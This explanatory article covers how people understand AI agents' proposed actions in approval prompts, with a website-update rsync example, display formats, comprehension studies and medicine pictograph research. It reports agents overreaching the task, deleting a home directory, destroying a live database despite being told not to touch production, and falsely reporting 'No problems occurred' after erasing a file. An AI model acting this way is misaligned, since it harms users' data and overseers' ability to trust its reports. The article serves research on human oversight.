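# Human comprehension of an AI agent's proposed actions in approval interfaces

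## What an approval request is and what it takes to understand one

An approval request is the screen where a person allows or refuses an action that an AI agent has proposed, while the agent waits. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with software tools, such as searching an inbox, editing files on a laptop, booking a flight or paying an invoice. Designers usually place approval requests before actions that cost money, reach other people or are hard to undo. The overseer is the person who reads the request and decides on it. This is often the person who gave the agent its task, but in a company it may be someone else.

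*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent acts. A language model only produces text, so developers give it descriptions of the tools it may use. The model invokes a tool by writing a tool call, which specifies one operation and its arguments, such as which file, which recipient or how much money. A separate program, the harness, runs the call, but it may first stop and ask the overseer to approve it. After running the call, the harness returns the result to the model, which writes the next call. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems and found such approval requests in 15.

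With per-action approval, the overseer answers separately for each tool call. Wang and his co-authors point out that one programming task, such as reworking an application's login code, can set off dozens of requests. With plan approval, the overseer answers once for a list of intended steps, before any of them runs. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, gives GitHub's Copilot Workspace as an example. Per-action approval shows the overseer the exact arguments, but only for one step at a time. A plan shows all the intended steps, but the tool calls may not exist yet, and a line such as "upload the new pages" could describe many different commands. Circumstances can also change after approval. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, an agent has a sensible plan for comparing prices at several shops, then finds that an item is out of stock or that the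 cheapest shop will not ship until next month.

### A website update

Suppose that the owner of a small shop asks an agent to publish the new version of the shop's website. The new pages are in a folder called `site` on the owner's laptop. The live website is on a server, in a folder that also holds, under `uploads`, the photographs that customers have sent in over the years. The laptop has no copy of those. The agent proposes this command:

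`rsync -a --delete ./site/ web:/var/www/`

Rsync is a widely used program for copying files between machines. The command breaks down as follows.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `rsync` | Copy files, sending only the differences between old and new versions |
| `-a` | Include all subfolders and preserve details such as permissions and dates |
| `--delete` | Remove files at the destination that have no counterpart in the source |
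| `./site/` | The source: the contents of the local folder `site` |
| `web:/var/www/` | The destination: the folder `/var/www/` on a machine named `web` |

So the command puts the new pages online and deletes everything in the server's folder that is missing from the laptop, including customers' photographs. Very small edits would change what it deletes. Adding `--exclude=uploads/` would keep the photographs, because rsync normally doesn't delete excluded files, according to its manual. Removing the slash after `site` would also keep them, but rsync would then put the new pages in a subfolder, `/var/www/site`, and delete only inside that subfolder, so visitors would still see the old website. The manual warns that `--delete` can be dangerous and recommends a trial run with `--dry-run`, which shows which files would be deleted without deleting any.

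### From intention to decision

The proposal changes form several times between the owner's intention and the overseer's decision, and information can be lost at each change.

An approval request starts with an intention, meaning the step the model settles on. "Publish the new version," for example, could mean replacing the old pages or making the server identical to the local folder. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 76, the model pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive, and in 50 it took on a wider scope than the task called for. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for is called overreach. If the intention is wrong, even a perfectly accurate approval request describes the wrong action.

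The agent then turns its intention into a tool call, and a sound intention can produce a faulty command. Zhong and colleagues count 27 reports of incorrect tool use. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On a command line, a tilde stands for the user's home directory unless it is quoted or escaped, so the command deleted the whole home directory. A screen that accurately showed the agent's intention, "delete the file named ~", would still have misled the overseer about what the command would do.

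Next, the interface has to describe the call, whether as the raw command, a list of arguments or a plain-language summary. A raw command doesn't show its effects. Zhong and colleagues observe that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet whoever approves it authorizes any code in the script. A summary can also leave out details. "Copy the new website to the server" accurately describes the rsync command but doesn't mention the deletion. The call could also change between approval and execution. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, addresses this by having the system save the exact call with its arguments, suspend that chain of work and resume from the saved copy once the overseer agrees. This ensures that the executed call matches the approved one, but it doesn't correct a misleading description.

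Older research on warnings helps explain the human side of approval. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted a model from that research to computer security. A person has to notice a message, keep attending to it for long enough, understand it and know what to do in response. Cranor treats these steps as a checklist more than a strict sequence, because people skip and repeat them. Attention can fail even when the display hides nothing. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes an AI diagnosis of a command that deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items look like ordinary project folders, but the last, `~/`, is the home directory. Someone who reads the beginning of the line and guesses the rest will be confident and wrong about what the command does. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people answer many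 requests, makes such guessing more likely.

To form a belief about the result, the overseer usually has to add facts that are not on the screen. For example, an overseer can't tell from the rsync command, however carefully they read it, that `/var/www/` contains the only copy of some photographs.

An overseer who understands a request correctly may still not make a good decision about it. Cranor separates understanding a warning from knowing what to do about it. The shop owner who realizes that the photographs would be lost still wants the new website online, and neither "allow" nor "refuse" would put the site online and keep the photographs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a third option, "Modify", which opens the arguments for editing, so an overseer who knew how could add the missing exclusion. An overseer who knows that something is wrong but not how to fix it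 needs a way to explain the objection to the agent.

### Three levels of comprehension

Understanding an approval request means knowing what the action will do, what will follow from it, and whether that matches what the user asked for. A person can know what the action will do without knowing what will follow or whether that matches what the user asked for.

A programmer can read the literal action from the rsync line, which copies a folder's contents to a server and deletes any files there that aren't in the folder. A shop owner without technical training may recognize only "site", "web" and the English word "delete", and might come to the reasonable and partly correct conclusion that the agent is about to delete the old pages and put up new ones.

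The consequences depend on the state of the server. The command deletes the photographs, which breaks any pages that display them, and the photographs can be recovered only if they were backed up. The shop owner may be better placed than a hired programmer to foresee this, because the owner knows that customers send in photographs. But that knowledge helps only if the owner understands that the command deletes files outside the new website.

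Judging fit means comparing those consequences with what the user wants. The owner asked for a new version of the website, not for the server to be cleared out, so the deletion is overreach. But an owner who had decided to close the photo gallery and wanted the server to match the laptop exactly could have good reason to approve the same command. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that whether an instruction to delete all temporary files in a project folder is safe depends on the user's project and way of working, which no list of forbidden operations captures. They conclude that people are the only available authority on whether an action serves the user's actual goals. That seems right about goals, but it doesn't follow that people can judge the action, because an overseer who misses the consequences can't tell whether they fit the goal.

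A person can understand a command and still not know what it will affect. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes how the course creator Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of a teaching platform while working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Grigorev teaches Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file recording what it manages. The agent was removing duplicate resources created after a small setup mistake on a new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) traced the incident, and Grigorev had told it not to touch production. The agent then unpacked an archive that replaced the working record with the one for the live system. When it suggested running `terraform destroy` to finish the clean-up, Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. Grigorev knew exactly what the command does, but not that it now applied to the live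 database. Grigorev also expected the backups to survive, but they disappeared from the account along with the database; Amazon's support staff later restored a copy. The agent was running with permission prompts switched off, so Grigorev gave consent in conversation rather than on an approval screen. A prompt showing only the words `terraform destroy` would have added nothing that Grigorev did not already know.

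These levels resemble those of situation awareness, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995 for people such as pilots, who must keep track of a changing system. Endsley distinguished perception of the relevant elements, comprehension of what they mean together, and projection of what will happen next. In the website example, perception is noticing `--delete` and the server's address, comprehension is understanding that the command removes unmatched files from the live server, and projection is foreseeing the loss of the photographs. The two schemes do not match exactly. Knowing the literal action takes both perception and some comprehension, and fit has no level of its own in Endsley's scheme, where a person's goals already shape what counts as understanding the situation. Keeping fit separate is useful for approval requests because the overseer may not be the person whose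 goals are at stake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) draws on Endsley's levels to propose that an approval screen should state the combined effect of an action and repeat the user's original instruction word for word.

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, uses a later adaptation for agents that defines the levels as what the agent is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. This moves the focus from the world to the agent, so someone could know the agent's next five steps without knowing that one of them destroys the photographs.

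### How researchers measure comprehension

Studies use four main methods to test what a reader has understood. Researchers can ask people to explain the request in their own words, which reveals misreadings that nobody thought to test for, though someone has to judge the answers. They can ask comprehension questions, such as what will happen to a file that exists only on the server. The answers are easier to score, but that particular question already points to the danger. Researchers can also have people carry out the instruction, which suits assembly leaflets because the finished shelf shows whether the reader understood. An overseer does not carry out the agent's command, so the nearest equivalent might be asking the overseer to mark which files will remain afterwards. Lastly, researchers can plant bad proposals among good ones and record whether overseers refuse them.

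Asking people how well they understand is a weaker substitute. Daronnat and colleagues had 180 people play a missile-defense game with one of six explanatory displays. Performance differed significantly between displays, but self-rated situation awareness did not. The displays may have changed performance without changing awareness, or awareness may have differed in ways the players could not report.

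Testing people with planted proposals comes closest to an overseer's job, but the results are also the easiest to misread. People approve requests because they understand them, but also because they trust the agent, want to get on with their work, or are in the habit of approving. When most requests are harmless, an overseer who approves everything without reading it will be right most of the time. Approving a harmful action doesn't prove that the overseer misunderstood it, because they may have foreseen the damage and accepted it.

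Refusal is just as ambiguous, because a person may refuse out of confusion or general caution. Hossain and colleagues therefore gave each participant six harmful and six harmless proposals, and scored comprehension separately from the decisions. They report the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that overseers approve (the unsafe approval rate) and the share of harmless, wanted proposals that they approve (the legitimate approval rate). An interface that frightened people into refusing everything would bring both rates to zero, so it would look perfect if only the unsafe approval rate were reported. Signal detection theory offers a formal way to measure separately how well people tell good proposals from bad ones and how readily they approve proposals in general.

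An overseer can score well on both rates by using a shortcut, if the test proposals happen to reward it. For example, an overseer who refuses anything containing the word "delete" would refuse the rsync command and look alert, but would also refuse the corrected version that spares the photographs. They would also approve `python3 setup.py` regardless of what the script contained.

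## Commands, tool arguments and plain-language descriptions

The text of an approval request can range from a bare "Allow this action?" to a full account of what will happen. The overseer has to supply whatever the screen leaves out. The table shows six forms the request might take for the website update from the previous section.

| Display | The website update in that form | What the overseer must already know |
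|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Allow this action? | What the agent is about to do, and everything in the rows below |
| Raw command | `rsync -a --delete ./site/ web:/var/www/` | How rsync works and what is on the server |
| Exact arguments | Source: `./site/`. Destination: `web:/var/www/`. Delete unmatched files: yes | What counts as unmatched and what is on the server |
| Line-by-line changes | In `index.html`, remove "Open until 5 pm" and add "Open until 6 pm" | What the changed lines do, and whether anything besides text will change |
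| Vague paraphrase | Update the live website with the new pages | That the update also deletes files, and which ones |
| Description of consequences | Put the new pages online and delete everything else in the server's web folder, including the customers' photographs in `uploads` | Whether another copy exists and whether the owner wants to keep the photographs |

When arguments are labeled, readers don't have to parse the command's syntax to understand them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding the exact arguments to a short description raised comprehension scores from 57.1% to 67.9% and lowered the unsafe approval rate from 55.0% to 43.3%.

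The line-by-line view, which programmers call a diff, marks the lines that an edit removes and adds. Readers who know what those lines do when the program runs can check every change without relying on a summary. Diffs work poorly for anything other than text. For the rsync command, a diff could at best list the photographs as deleted files. People can also approve a diff without reading it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users who automatically accepted a coding agent's changes understood the code less well than users who reviewed each file, though users who choose to review may also differ in other ways.

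The vague paraphrase, "Update the live website with the new pages", is easy to read, but it is worse than the raw command in one respect, because it doesn't mention deletion. A shop owner who doesn't know rsync can still spot the word "delete" in the command.

### What products display

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 papers and 21 production systems up to April 2026, and examined what overseers see. They found a bare approval question in ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to outside services, and in the default settings of Manus, a general-purpose agent. Claude Code shows the raw command by default, and shows diffs for file edits. The programming agent Devin also shows diffs when it submits finished code for review. Google's Gemini CLI adds an explanation of the risk when its agent requests wider permissions. GitHub Copilot's agent mode starts with a summary that the overseer can expand.

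File edits and plans get the most detailed displays, while most approval prompts show one raw command on a single line. The reason is at least partly technical. When an agent edits a file with a built-in tool, the harness makes the edit itself and can work out the file's contents before and after. When the agent runs a shell command, which is a line of text that the operating system's command interpreter carries out, the harness can show only that text. Agents also use shell commands for whatever their built-in tools can't do, so the least predictable actions often get the least detailed display.

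The survey relied on documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so it describes how companies designed their prompts and doesn't count the prompts people actually answer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and also found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

Many commands don't contain the information that anyone, technical or not, would need to judge them. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate what technical users can do when they write that raw command text lets these users, but typically not other people, judge an action.

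### Commands that hide their effects

In 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user's review of the agent's actions was part of the problem. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by switching prompts off, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. Some reports fall into both groups. These figures don't measure how often prompts fail in ordinary use, because they come from people who noticed a problem and reported it publicly, mostly as GitHub issues.

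Some prompts are uninformative because they are long. For example, a user asked OpenAI's programming agent Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex asked permission to run a line of shell code that changed a setting, checked that the file existed, prepared an error message in case it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part that made the replacement. A user who chose that option to avoid reading such a line again would be approving in advance a command that can rewrite other files too.

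Short commands can be even harder to understand. `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code is in the file `setup.py`, looks routine because Python projects have traditionally used a file of that name for installation. But the command would look the same if the file deleted the user's documents, or if somebody had changed the file since the user last approved the command. The user would have to read the script and any other files it runs, so skill at reading commands doesn't help here.

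Zhong and colleagues describe a project that depends on a malicious package. During `cargo build`, the command that compiles a program written in the Rust language, the package's own script reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and alters the user's command-line settings. The overseer sees only an ordinary build command. To foresee the theft, they would have to inspect code that neither they nor the agent wrote.

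A useful plain-language description of a command that runs a script has to draw on the script's contents or on a record of what the script does. For example, "Run the project's setup script" is a correct translation of `python3 setup.py`, but it is as uninformative as the command itself.

### Plain labels on Android phones

Ordinary words can also mislead people even when they are accurate. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that Android phones showed before installing an app. It listed what the app could do, with large category headings and a smaller label for each permission. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

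Few people read the permissions screen when they install an Android app. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app. The same researchers watched 24 people install an app in an interview study. Four looked at the permissions, and ten didn't know that the screen listed any.

The survey showed people three permissions and asked what each would allow. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Among the 302 people who answered all three questions, the average score was 21%, and only eight got all three right. About half of the answers (53%) included at least one correct option, so people often had a rough idea of a permission but misjudged how far it went. Familiarity with the app didn't help much. When 25 interviewees explained the permissions of an app they had recently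 used, they described 39% correctly on average. One said of the labels, "I know what they mean in terms of the face value of the words," but said they didn't know what the labels meant technically.

The large headings caused many of the mistakes. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it would let the app charge their credit card, while 30 thought it would let the app make calls. Someone who read "Personal Information" above the permission to read contacts concluded that the app could access their passwords. A summary at the top of an agent's approval request could mislead people in the same way if it is broader than the action it describes.

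People also struggled to reason about missing permissions. Only nine of the 25 interviewees correctly answered whether their chosen app could send text messages without their knowledge. Many assumed that another permission on the list, such as internet access, would allow it. To rule that out, they needed to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts. The rsync command is similarly hard to judge. It is dangerous partly because it lacks `--exclude=uploads/`, and a reader who has never heard of that option can't notice that it is missing.

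Acting on a warning also didn't prove that someone understood it. Five interviewees could give details of a time they had refused an app because of its permissions, but one of them couldn't describe any permission correctly, and another described two out of seven correctly.

Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings state risks instead of resources, so that "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan", but they did not test the new wording. In principle, this advice should be easier to apply to agents than to Android apps. An app's permissions cover anything it might do after installation, so the phone could list only general powers. An agent's request concerns one action, so the description can name the files it will delete or the person it will email.

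### Explanations written by language models

Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and its designers could write a label for each in advance. Agents write new commands for each task, so descriptions of those commands have to be written as they are proposed. Two projects from 2024 tested explanations written by language models. The models are now far out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the test methods are still useful.

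Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RACONTEUR*, built a model that explains shell commands to security analysts. It describes each part of a command, summarizes the whole and names the type of attack, if there is one. Their example of two similar-looking commands shows why such explanations are needed. Both commands open a network connection to another computer, but one checks whether that computer is working properly and the other gives control of the user's command line to whoever is at the far end.

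Deng and colleagues asked 52 computer science students to rate explanations from one to five on criteria including how well they helped to tell whether a command was malicious. For malicious commands, the students rated RACONTEUR above GPT-4 and two other models. The study did not measure whether the students could tell malicious commands from harmless ones. Instead, the researchers gave the explanations to another language model, GPT-3.5, which classified 81.8% of commands correctly with RACONTEUR's explanations and 70.8% with GPT-4's. This suggests that RACONTEUR's explanations contained more of the relevant information, but not that people would have absorbed it.

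Ratings of explanations don't always match performance. The students gave GPT-3.5's brief explanations relatively poor marks, yet the classifier did slightly better with them (72.8%) than with GPT-4's. A reader can judge whether an explanation is clear and detailed, but not whether it omits something they don't know about. Feelings of understanding have the same weakness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), most of the software practitioners studied felt they understood what their agents produced but doubted how visible the agents' individual decisions were.

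*INTELLIEXPLAIN* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) tested whether people could use explanations of code to correct its errors. Twenty students with little or no programming experience completed tasks in Python and in SQL, a language for querying databases. GPT-3.5 had initially got each task wrong, so the students had to find the error and tell the model how to fix it. Ten of them used an ordinary chat window and usually asked for a line-by-line explanation. The explanations generally matched the code, but half of the students found them too long or complex, and many couldn't follow terms such as "recursion" or "JOIN". Some asked the model to simulate running the code, and it sometimes made up the expected result.

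The other ten used IntelliExplain, which gave a short description of Python code and turned SQL code back into a question that the student could compare with the original. In one case, the original question was how many left-handed winners had played in a tennis tournament. The restated question added "but their opponents were not left-handed", which exposed a condition in the SQL that nobody had asked for.

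| | Tasks completed with ordinary chat | Tasks completed with IntelliExplain | First explanations that exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 10.33% | 21.86% | 5 of 10 |
| Python | 26.44% | 51.75% | 7 of 10 |

The students' corrections also became more accurate, which is closer to a direct measure of comprehension. The wording of the explanations may not explain all of the improvement, because IntelliExplain also ran the code, showed the results and guided students through giving feedback. Even with this help, the students failed most of the SQL tasks.

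The last column of the table matters most for approval requests. All 20 of those explanations described the code accurately, but eight gave the reader no way to find the mistake. A description of a faulty command therefore has to be accurate and also differ from the description a correct command would get. "Update the live website with the new pages" is inadequate because it describes the rsync command equally well with and without the exclusion that protects the photographs.

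Newer studies test descriptions on people deciding whether to approve something. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten experienced researchers and developers reviewed cases in three text formats, and the research team scored their answers against a fixed key. The participants gave adequate answers in 18 of 20 reviews with plain source fragments and in all 20 with each of two more organized formats. Nobody approved anything unsafe. With scores that high, the test was too easy for this group to show much about which format is best.

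Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Each request described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved, with technical tool names hidden behind an icon. In one group, 34 participants decided on every action separately. They allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, but also 96 of 238 instances of overreach, or about 40%. Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Twelve let it read private messages, and seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

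It is unlikely that many of the participants who approved "read private messages" misread it. They probably understood the action and either thought it would be useful or didn't compare it with the task. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes from the participant's point of view, because Yan counted anything beyond the day's stated goals as overreach. Plain language can make the literal action clear, and a good description can add the consequences, but the overseer still has to remember what the user asked for and check the action against it. Participants still reported a high sense of control.

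### Who writes the description

Any description can differ from what runs, and how likely that is depends partly on who or what wrote it. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to describe its own action. It can draw on the user's request and its own earlier steps to give a reason for the action as well as a summary. But any mistake behind the command is likely to appear in the description too. An agent that has wrongly inferred that the server's folder contains only old web pages will describe the rsync command as replacing old web pages. An attacker whose text has taken over the agent may also influence the description. Agents don't reliably report their actions accurately even afterwards. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

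A second model can work from the command itself without seeing the agent's account of it. This removes one source of shared error, but the second model can make its own errors. Yan had a language model label software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its main label agreed with human judges 90% of the time. But when it labeled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels across runs, so an overseer could see "deletes data" one day and something milder another day. The model also read only the tool's name, description and input format, all written by the tool's developer, so it could label what a tool was able to do but not what a particular call would do.

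Ordinary software can record the agent's tool call without interpreting it. Hossain and colleagues make it a design principle that the tool, file and recipient on the screen should come from a monitoring program, not from the agent's paraphrase. The overseer then sees the real arguments even if the agent is confused or compromised. But recording the call doesn't reveal its effects, since a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does.

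Software has to monitor a command as it runs to reveal its effects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that lets an agent's commands run but keeps their changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of the files that the commands modified, deleted or renamed. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can stop a command before it opens a sensitive file and ask the user about that file by name. With the malicious Rust package, the user would see a request to read their SSH key instead of a request to run `cargo build`, which is much harder to judge.

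YoloFS would not have saved the shop owner's photographs, however, because it watches files on the owner's laptop and the rsync command deletes files on a server. For that command, the best available record is the list from rsync's own trial run. But the list might contain thousands of photographs with names like `IMG_2041.jpg`, and an owner in a hurry could easily scroll past them. A language model could condense it to "deletes 3,000 customer photographs", with the full list one click away. The model would only summarize rsync's output, so the owner could catch an error in the summary by checking the list.

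## What people understand from pictures alone

A picture could warn the shop owner about the photographs with no command or sentence to read. The simplest kind is a pictograph, which many studies call a pictogram: a drawing that stands for an object, an instruction or a warning. Much of the research on pictures without text concerns medicines and hazard signs, because pharmacists and safety engineers use pictographs for people who can't read a label or don't know its language.

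### How a drawing conveys meaning

Some drawings make sense because they look like what they represent. In *Pictogram comprehension and medication-use literacy among undergraduate students* (Saramunee, Sungthong and colleagues, 2025), 97.6% of the Thai students shown a pictograph for ear drops understood it. A viewer who has never seen such a drawing can recognize the ear and guess what the drawing means.

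Other drawings depend on a convention that viewers have to learn. A red circle with a diagonal slash means prohibition because the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and similar bodies have standardized it, and because people see it on doors and packets. Stars circling a head mean dizziness to people who grew up with certain comics, but in *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers*, by Dowse, Okeyo and colleagues (2023), some South African viewers took them for a migraine, a stroke or worry.

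Most instructions have to be shown as a scene from which the viewer infers what to do. "Do not take this medicine if you are pregnant" might be drawn as a pregnant woman, a tablet and a slash. The viewer has to work out that the tablet is the medicine in the packet, that the woman stands for any pregnant patient, and that the slash forbids taking the tablet while pregnant, not the pregnancy itself. If one piece is missing, the viewer can infer the wrong thing. In a Dutch study (van Beusekom, Land-Zandstra and colleagues, 2017, *Pharmaceutical pictograms for low-literate patients*), one pictograph was meant to warn women not to use a medicine while breastfeeding, but it didn't show a tablet. A participant wondered why breastfeeding was forbidden.

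### How researchers test pictographs

Researchers usually show people a pictograph without its caption, ask what it means, and compare the share of correct answers with a pass mark. According to a report on safety symbols by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2019), ANSI's criterion requires at least 85% of answers to be correct and fewer than 5% to be critical confusions, meaning answers that reverse the message or could lead someone into danger.

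The lower international pass mark is 67%. Dowse and colleagues attribute it to ISO 9186-1, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), while van Beusekom and colleagues attribute it to another, ISO 3864. The summary of ISO 9186-1 in ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014) describes a method for measuring comprehension but mentions no pass mark. It recommends adding text when designers can't find a symbol that people understand without it. Van Beusekom and colleagues doubt that 67% is enough for critical safety information, since a third of patients could misread a pictograph that passes.

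Measured comprehension depends heavily on how strictly researchers score answers. CPSC's contractor tested 20 symbols on 80 adults, who also saw a photograph of the kind of product each symbol would appear on, and only two symbols passed. For a symbol warning that furniture can tip over onto a climbing child, 56.3% of people gave a fully correct answer, but 80% were at least partly correct. Many published results are therefore hard to interpret. *Pharmaceutical pictograms for low-literate medication users* (Van Beusekom, 2017) reviewed 60 studies of medicine pictographs and found that they rarely reported their scoring criteria.

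The form of the question also matters, because multiple-choice questions offer the correct meaning to people who might never have thought of it. According to CPSC's *Meeting of the ANSI Committee Z535 on Safety Signs and Colors* (2021), the committee voted to remove multiple-choice tests from the standard because open questions don't give people clues.

### Results from five countries

For *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines*, Gutierrez, Patikorn and Anantachoti (2022) gave each viewer a flipbook of 108 pictographs and 20 seconds to explain each one. The South African and Dutch researchers also asked for spoken explanations, and the Thai students wrote theirs. For *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2022) had people in South Korea choose from four possible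 meanings. Most of the researchers used only one pass mark, so some of the counts below come from applying both to the published scores. Those counts don't account for critical confusions.

| Country | Viewers | Pictographs | Reached 67% | Reached 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 52 adults | 108 | Not reported | 17 |
| South Africa | 90 isiXhosa-speaking adults with at most 12 years of school | 10 | 8 | 5 |
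| Netherlands | 197 pharmacy visitors | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Thailand | 637 undergraduates | 30 | 21 | 10 |
| South Korea (multiple choice) | 375 adults | 12 | 11 | 11 |

The Philippine result understates how well the typical participant did. The median participant understood 71 of the 108 pictographs, but a pictograph passed only if at least 45 of the 52 participants understood it. "Take 3 times a day" missed that threshold by one person. The South African participants averaged 7.9 out of 10, after an interviewer had taken them through a sample drawing. Their pictograph for fever also contained the English words "hot" and "fever", so it didn't test the picture alone.

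Saramunee and colleagues applied the 85% mark to each student's score, counting students as proficient if they scored at least 26 out of 30. The average score was 21.8, and 17.5% of the students were proficient. ANSI instead uses the mark to judge whether enough people understand a particular symbol.

Some of the lowest scores may reflect strict marking. Only 6.75% of the Thai students correctly explained a pictograph meaning "store in the ordinary compartment of the refrigerator". The paper lists "Store the medicine in the refrigerator" as a common wrong answer, but places it under a pictograph about vaginal insertion, apparently because of a numbering mistake. If that answer belongs to the refrigerator pictograph, many students understood most of the message and lost the point for leaving out the compartment. In the Philippines, a common answer marked wrong for "Insert into rectum" was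 "Insert suppository".

### What is hard to draw

Objects and places are relatively easy to draw because a viewer only has to name them. *Communicating cancer treatment with pictogram-based timeline visualizations* tested pictographs and photographs of eight terms, such as "hospital" and "pill", on 306 people. Six pictographs reached 85% recognition, but only four photographs did. The photograph of a hospital reached 43%, perhaps because it shows one particular building, while a drawing can keep only the features that hospitals share.

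General ideas are harder to convey in a picture. A drawing of a person in pain has to show the pain in a particular place, and only 51.1% of the South African participants understood the pictograph for general body pain. Others thought it meant arthritis, a sore shoulder or chest pain.

Pictographs of simple prohibitions can work very well. In Thailand, 99.2% of students understood the one that meant pregnant women should not take a medicine. But a slash through a complicated scene doesn't show which part is forbidden. Only 40.6% understood the pictograph for "Do not take multiple medications together", and common wrong answers included "Dangerous drugs" and "External drugs".

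People misunderstand conditions and timing mainly when a picture combines them. In the Philippines, "Take 2 times a day" and "Take with meal" each scored 92.3%, but "Take 2 times a day with meals" scored 26.9%. Many people answered "Take medicine after eating", which drops the number and changes the timing. In the Thai results, the score for taking a medicine four times a day also fell, from 56.6% to 10.4%, when the pictograph specified food as well. One of the most common wrong answers gave all four times but left out the food. A drawing puts the two instructions side by side without a joining word such as "with", so the viewer has to notice both and work out how they relate.

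Cause and effect are hard to tell apart in a still picture because it doesn't show which came first. Kim and colleagues tested a picture of a drop of blood under a nose, meant to warn that a medicine may cause bleeding. Nearly half of participants (48.8%) chose a wrong meaning, and many of them thought they should apply the medicine through the nose. Some Filipino viewers took a warning about dizziness to mean that the medicine treats insomnia. Dutch viewers who recognized a heart and a tablet weren't sure whether the medicine was good for the heart or dangerous for people with heart problems.

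Questions may be the hardest messages to convey with pictures alone. Only one of the 52 Filipino participants understood the picture for "Are you pregnant or do you plan to become pregnant?" Most often, people answered "Pregnant", recognizing what the drawing showed but not that it represented a question. Nobody understood the picture for "Are you taking any other medicines?"

People don't always notice that they have misread a picture. Van Beusekom and colleagues asked participants to rate how certain they were of their answers from one to ten. For a pictograph meaning "medication to treat high blood pressure", 28 people gave a nine or ten, and 19 of them were wrong. This pictograph had the worst result, and for seven of the ten pictographs at most 13% of such confident answers were wrong. But an overseer who is sure of a wrong reading has no reason to ask for the command or a written explanation.

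### Does literacy predict understanding?

People who struggle with text may also struggle with pictographs, which are often designed for them. Dowse and colleagues found that people with inadequate health literacy (the ability to understand and use health information) averaged 7.0 out of 10 on the pictographs, compared with 8.1 for the middle group and 9.0 for people with adequate health literacy. In the Netherlands, people with low literacy did significantly worse on nine of the ten pictographs, and only two pictographs reached 67% comprehension in that group.

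After accounting for age, education and other characteristics, however, Kim and colleagues found that people with adequate and inadequate health literacy made almost the same number of mistakes. The Thai study had mixed results. Students with high medication literacy averaged 22.0 out of 30 and the others 20.3, but the association between medication literacy and scoring at least 26 was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for field of study, grades and other factors. Only 83 students had low medication literacy, so the study could have missed a substantial effect.

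The multiple-choice format probably explains part of the disagreement. Participants in the Korean study got only about 9% of the answers wrong, which left little room for literacy to make a difference. For "Insert into your rectum", 0.5% chose a wrong answer. When people had to explain a pictograph with the same meaning in their own words, 53% in Thailand and 58% in the Philippines got it wrong. The drawings and populations also differed, so the format can't account for the whole gap, but it very likely contributed.

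The studies also differed in who took part and how they measured literacy. In the Korean study, 71% of participants had a college education, while nobody in the South African study had studied beyond school. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how well they knew 66 medical words, which may partly measure confidence, whereas the South African test included reading and explaining part of a medicine leaflet.

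Education may also account for some of the apparent effect of literacy. The South African and Dutch comparisons didn't adjust for education, and the Dutch participants with low literacy were older and less likely to work in medicine. In the Korean study, more educated people made fewer mistakes even after adjustment. In the Philippines, people who hadn't studied beyond Grade 12 understood about 22 fewer of the 108 pictographs than those who had, after adjustment for age, sex and response time.

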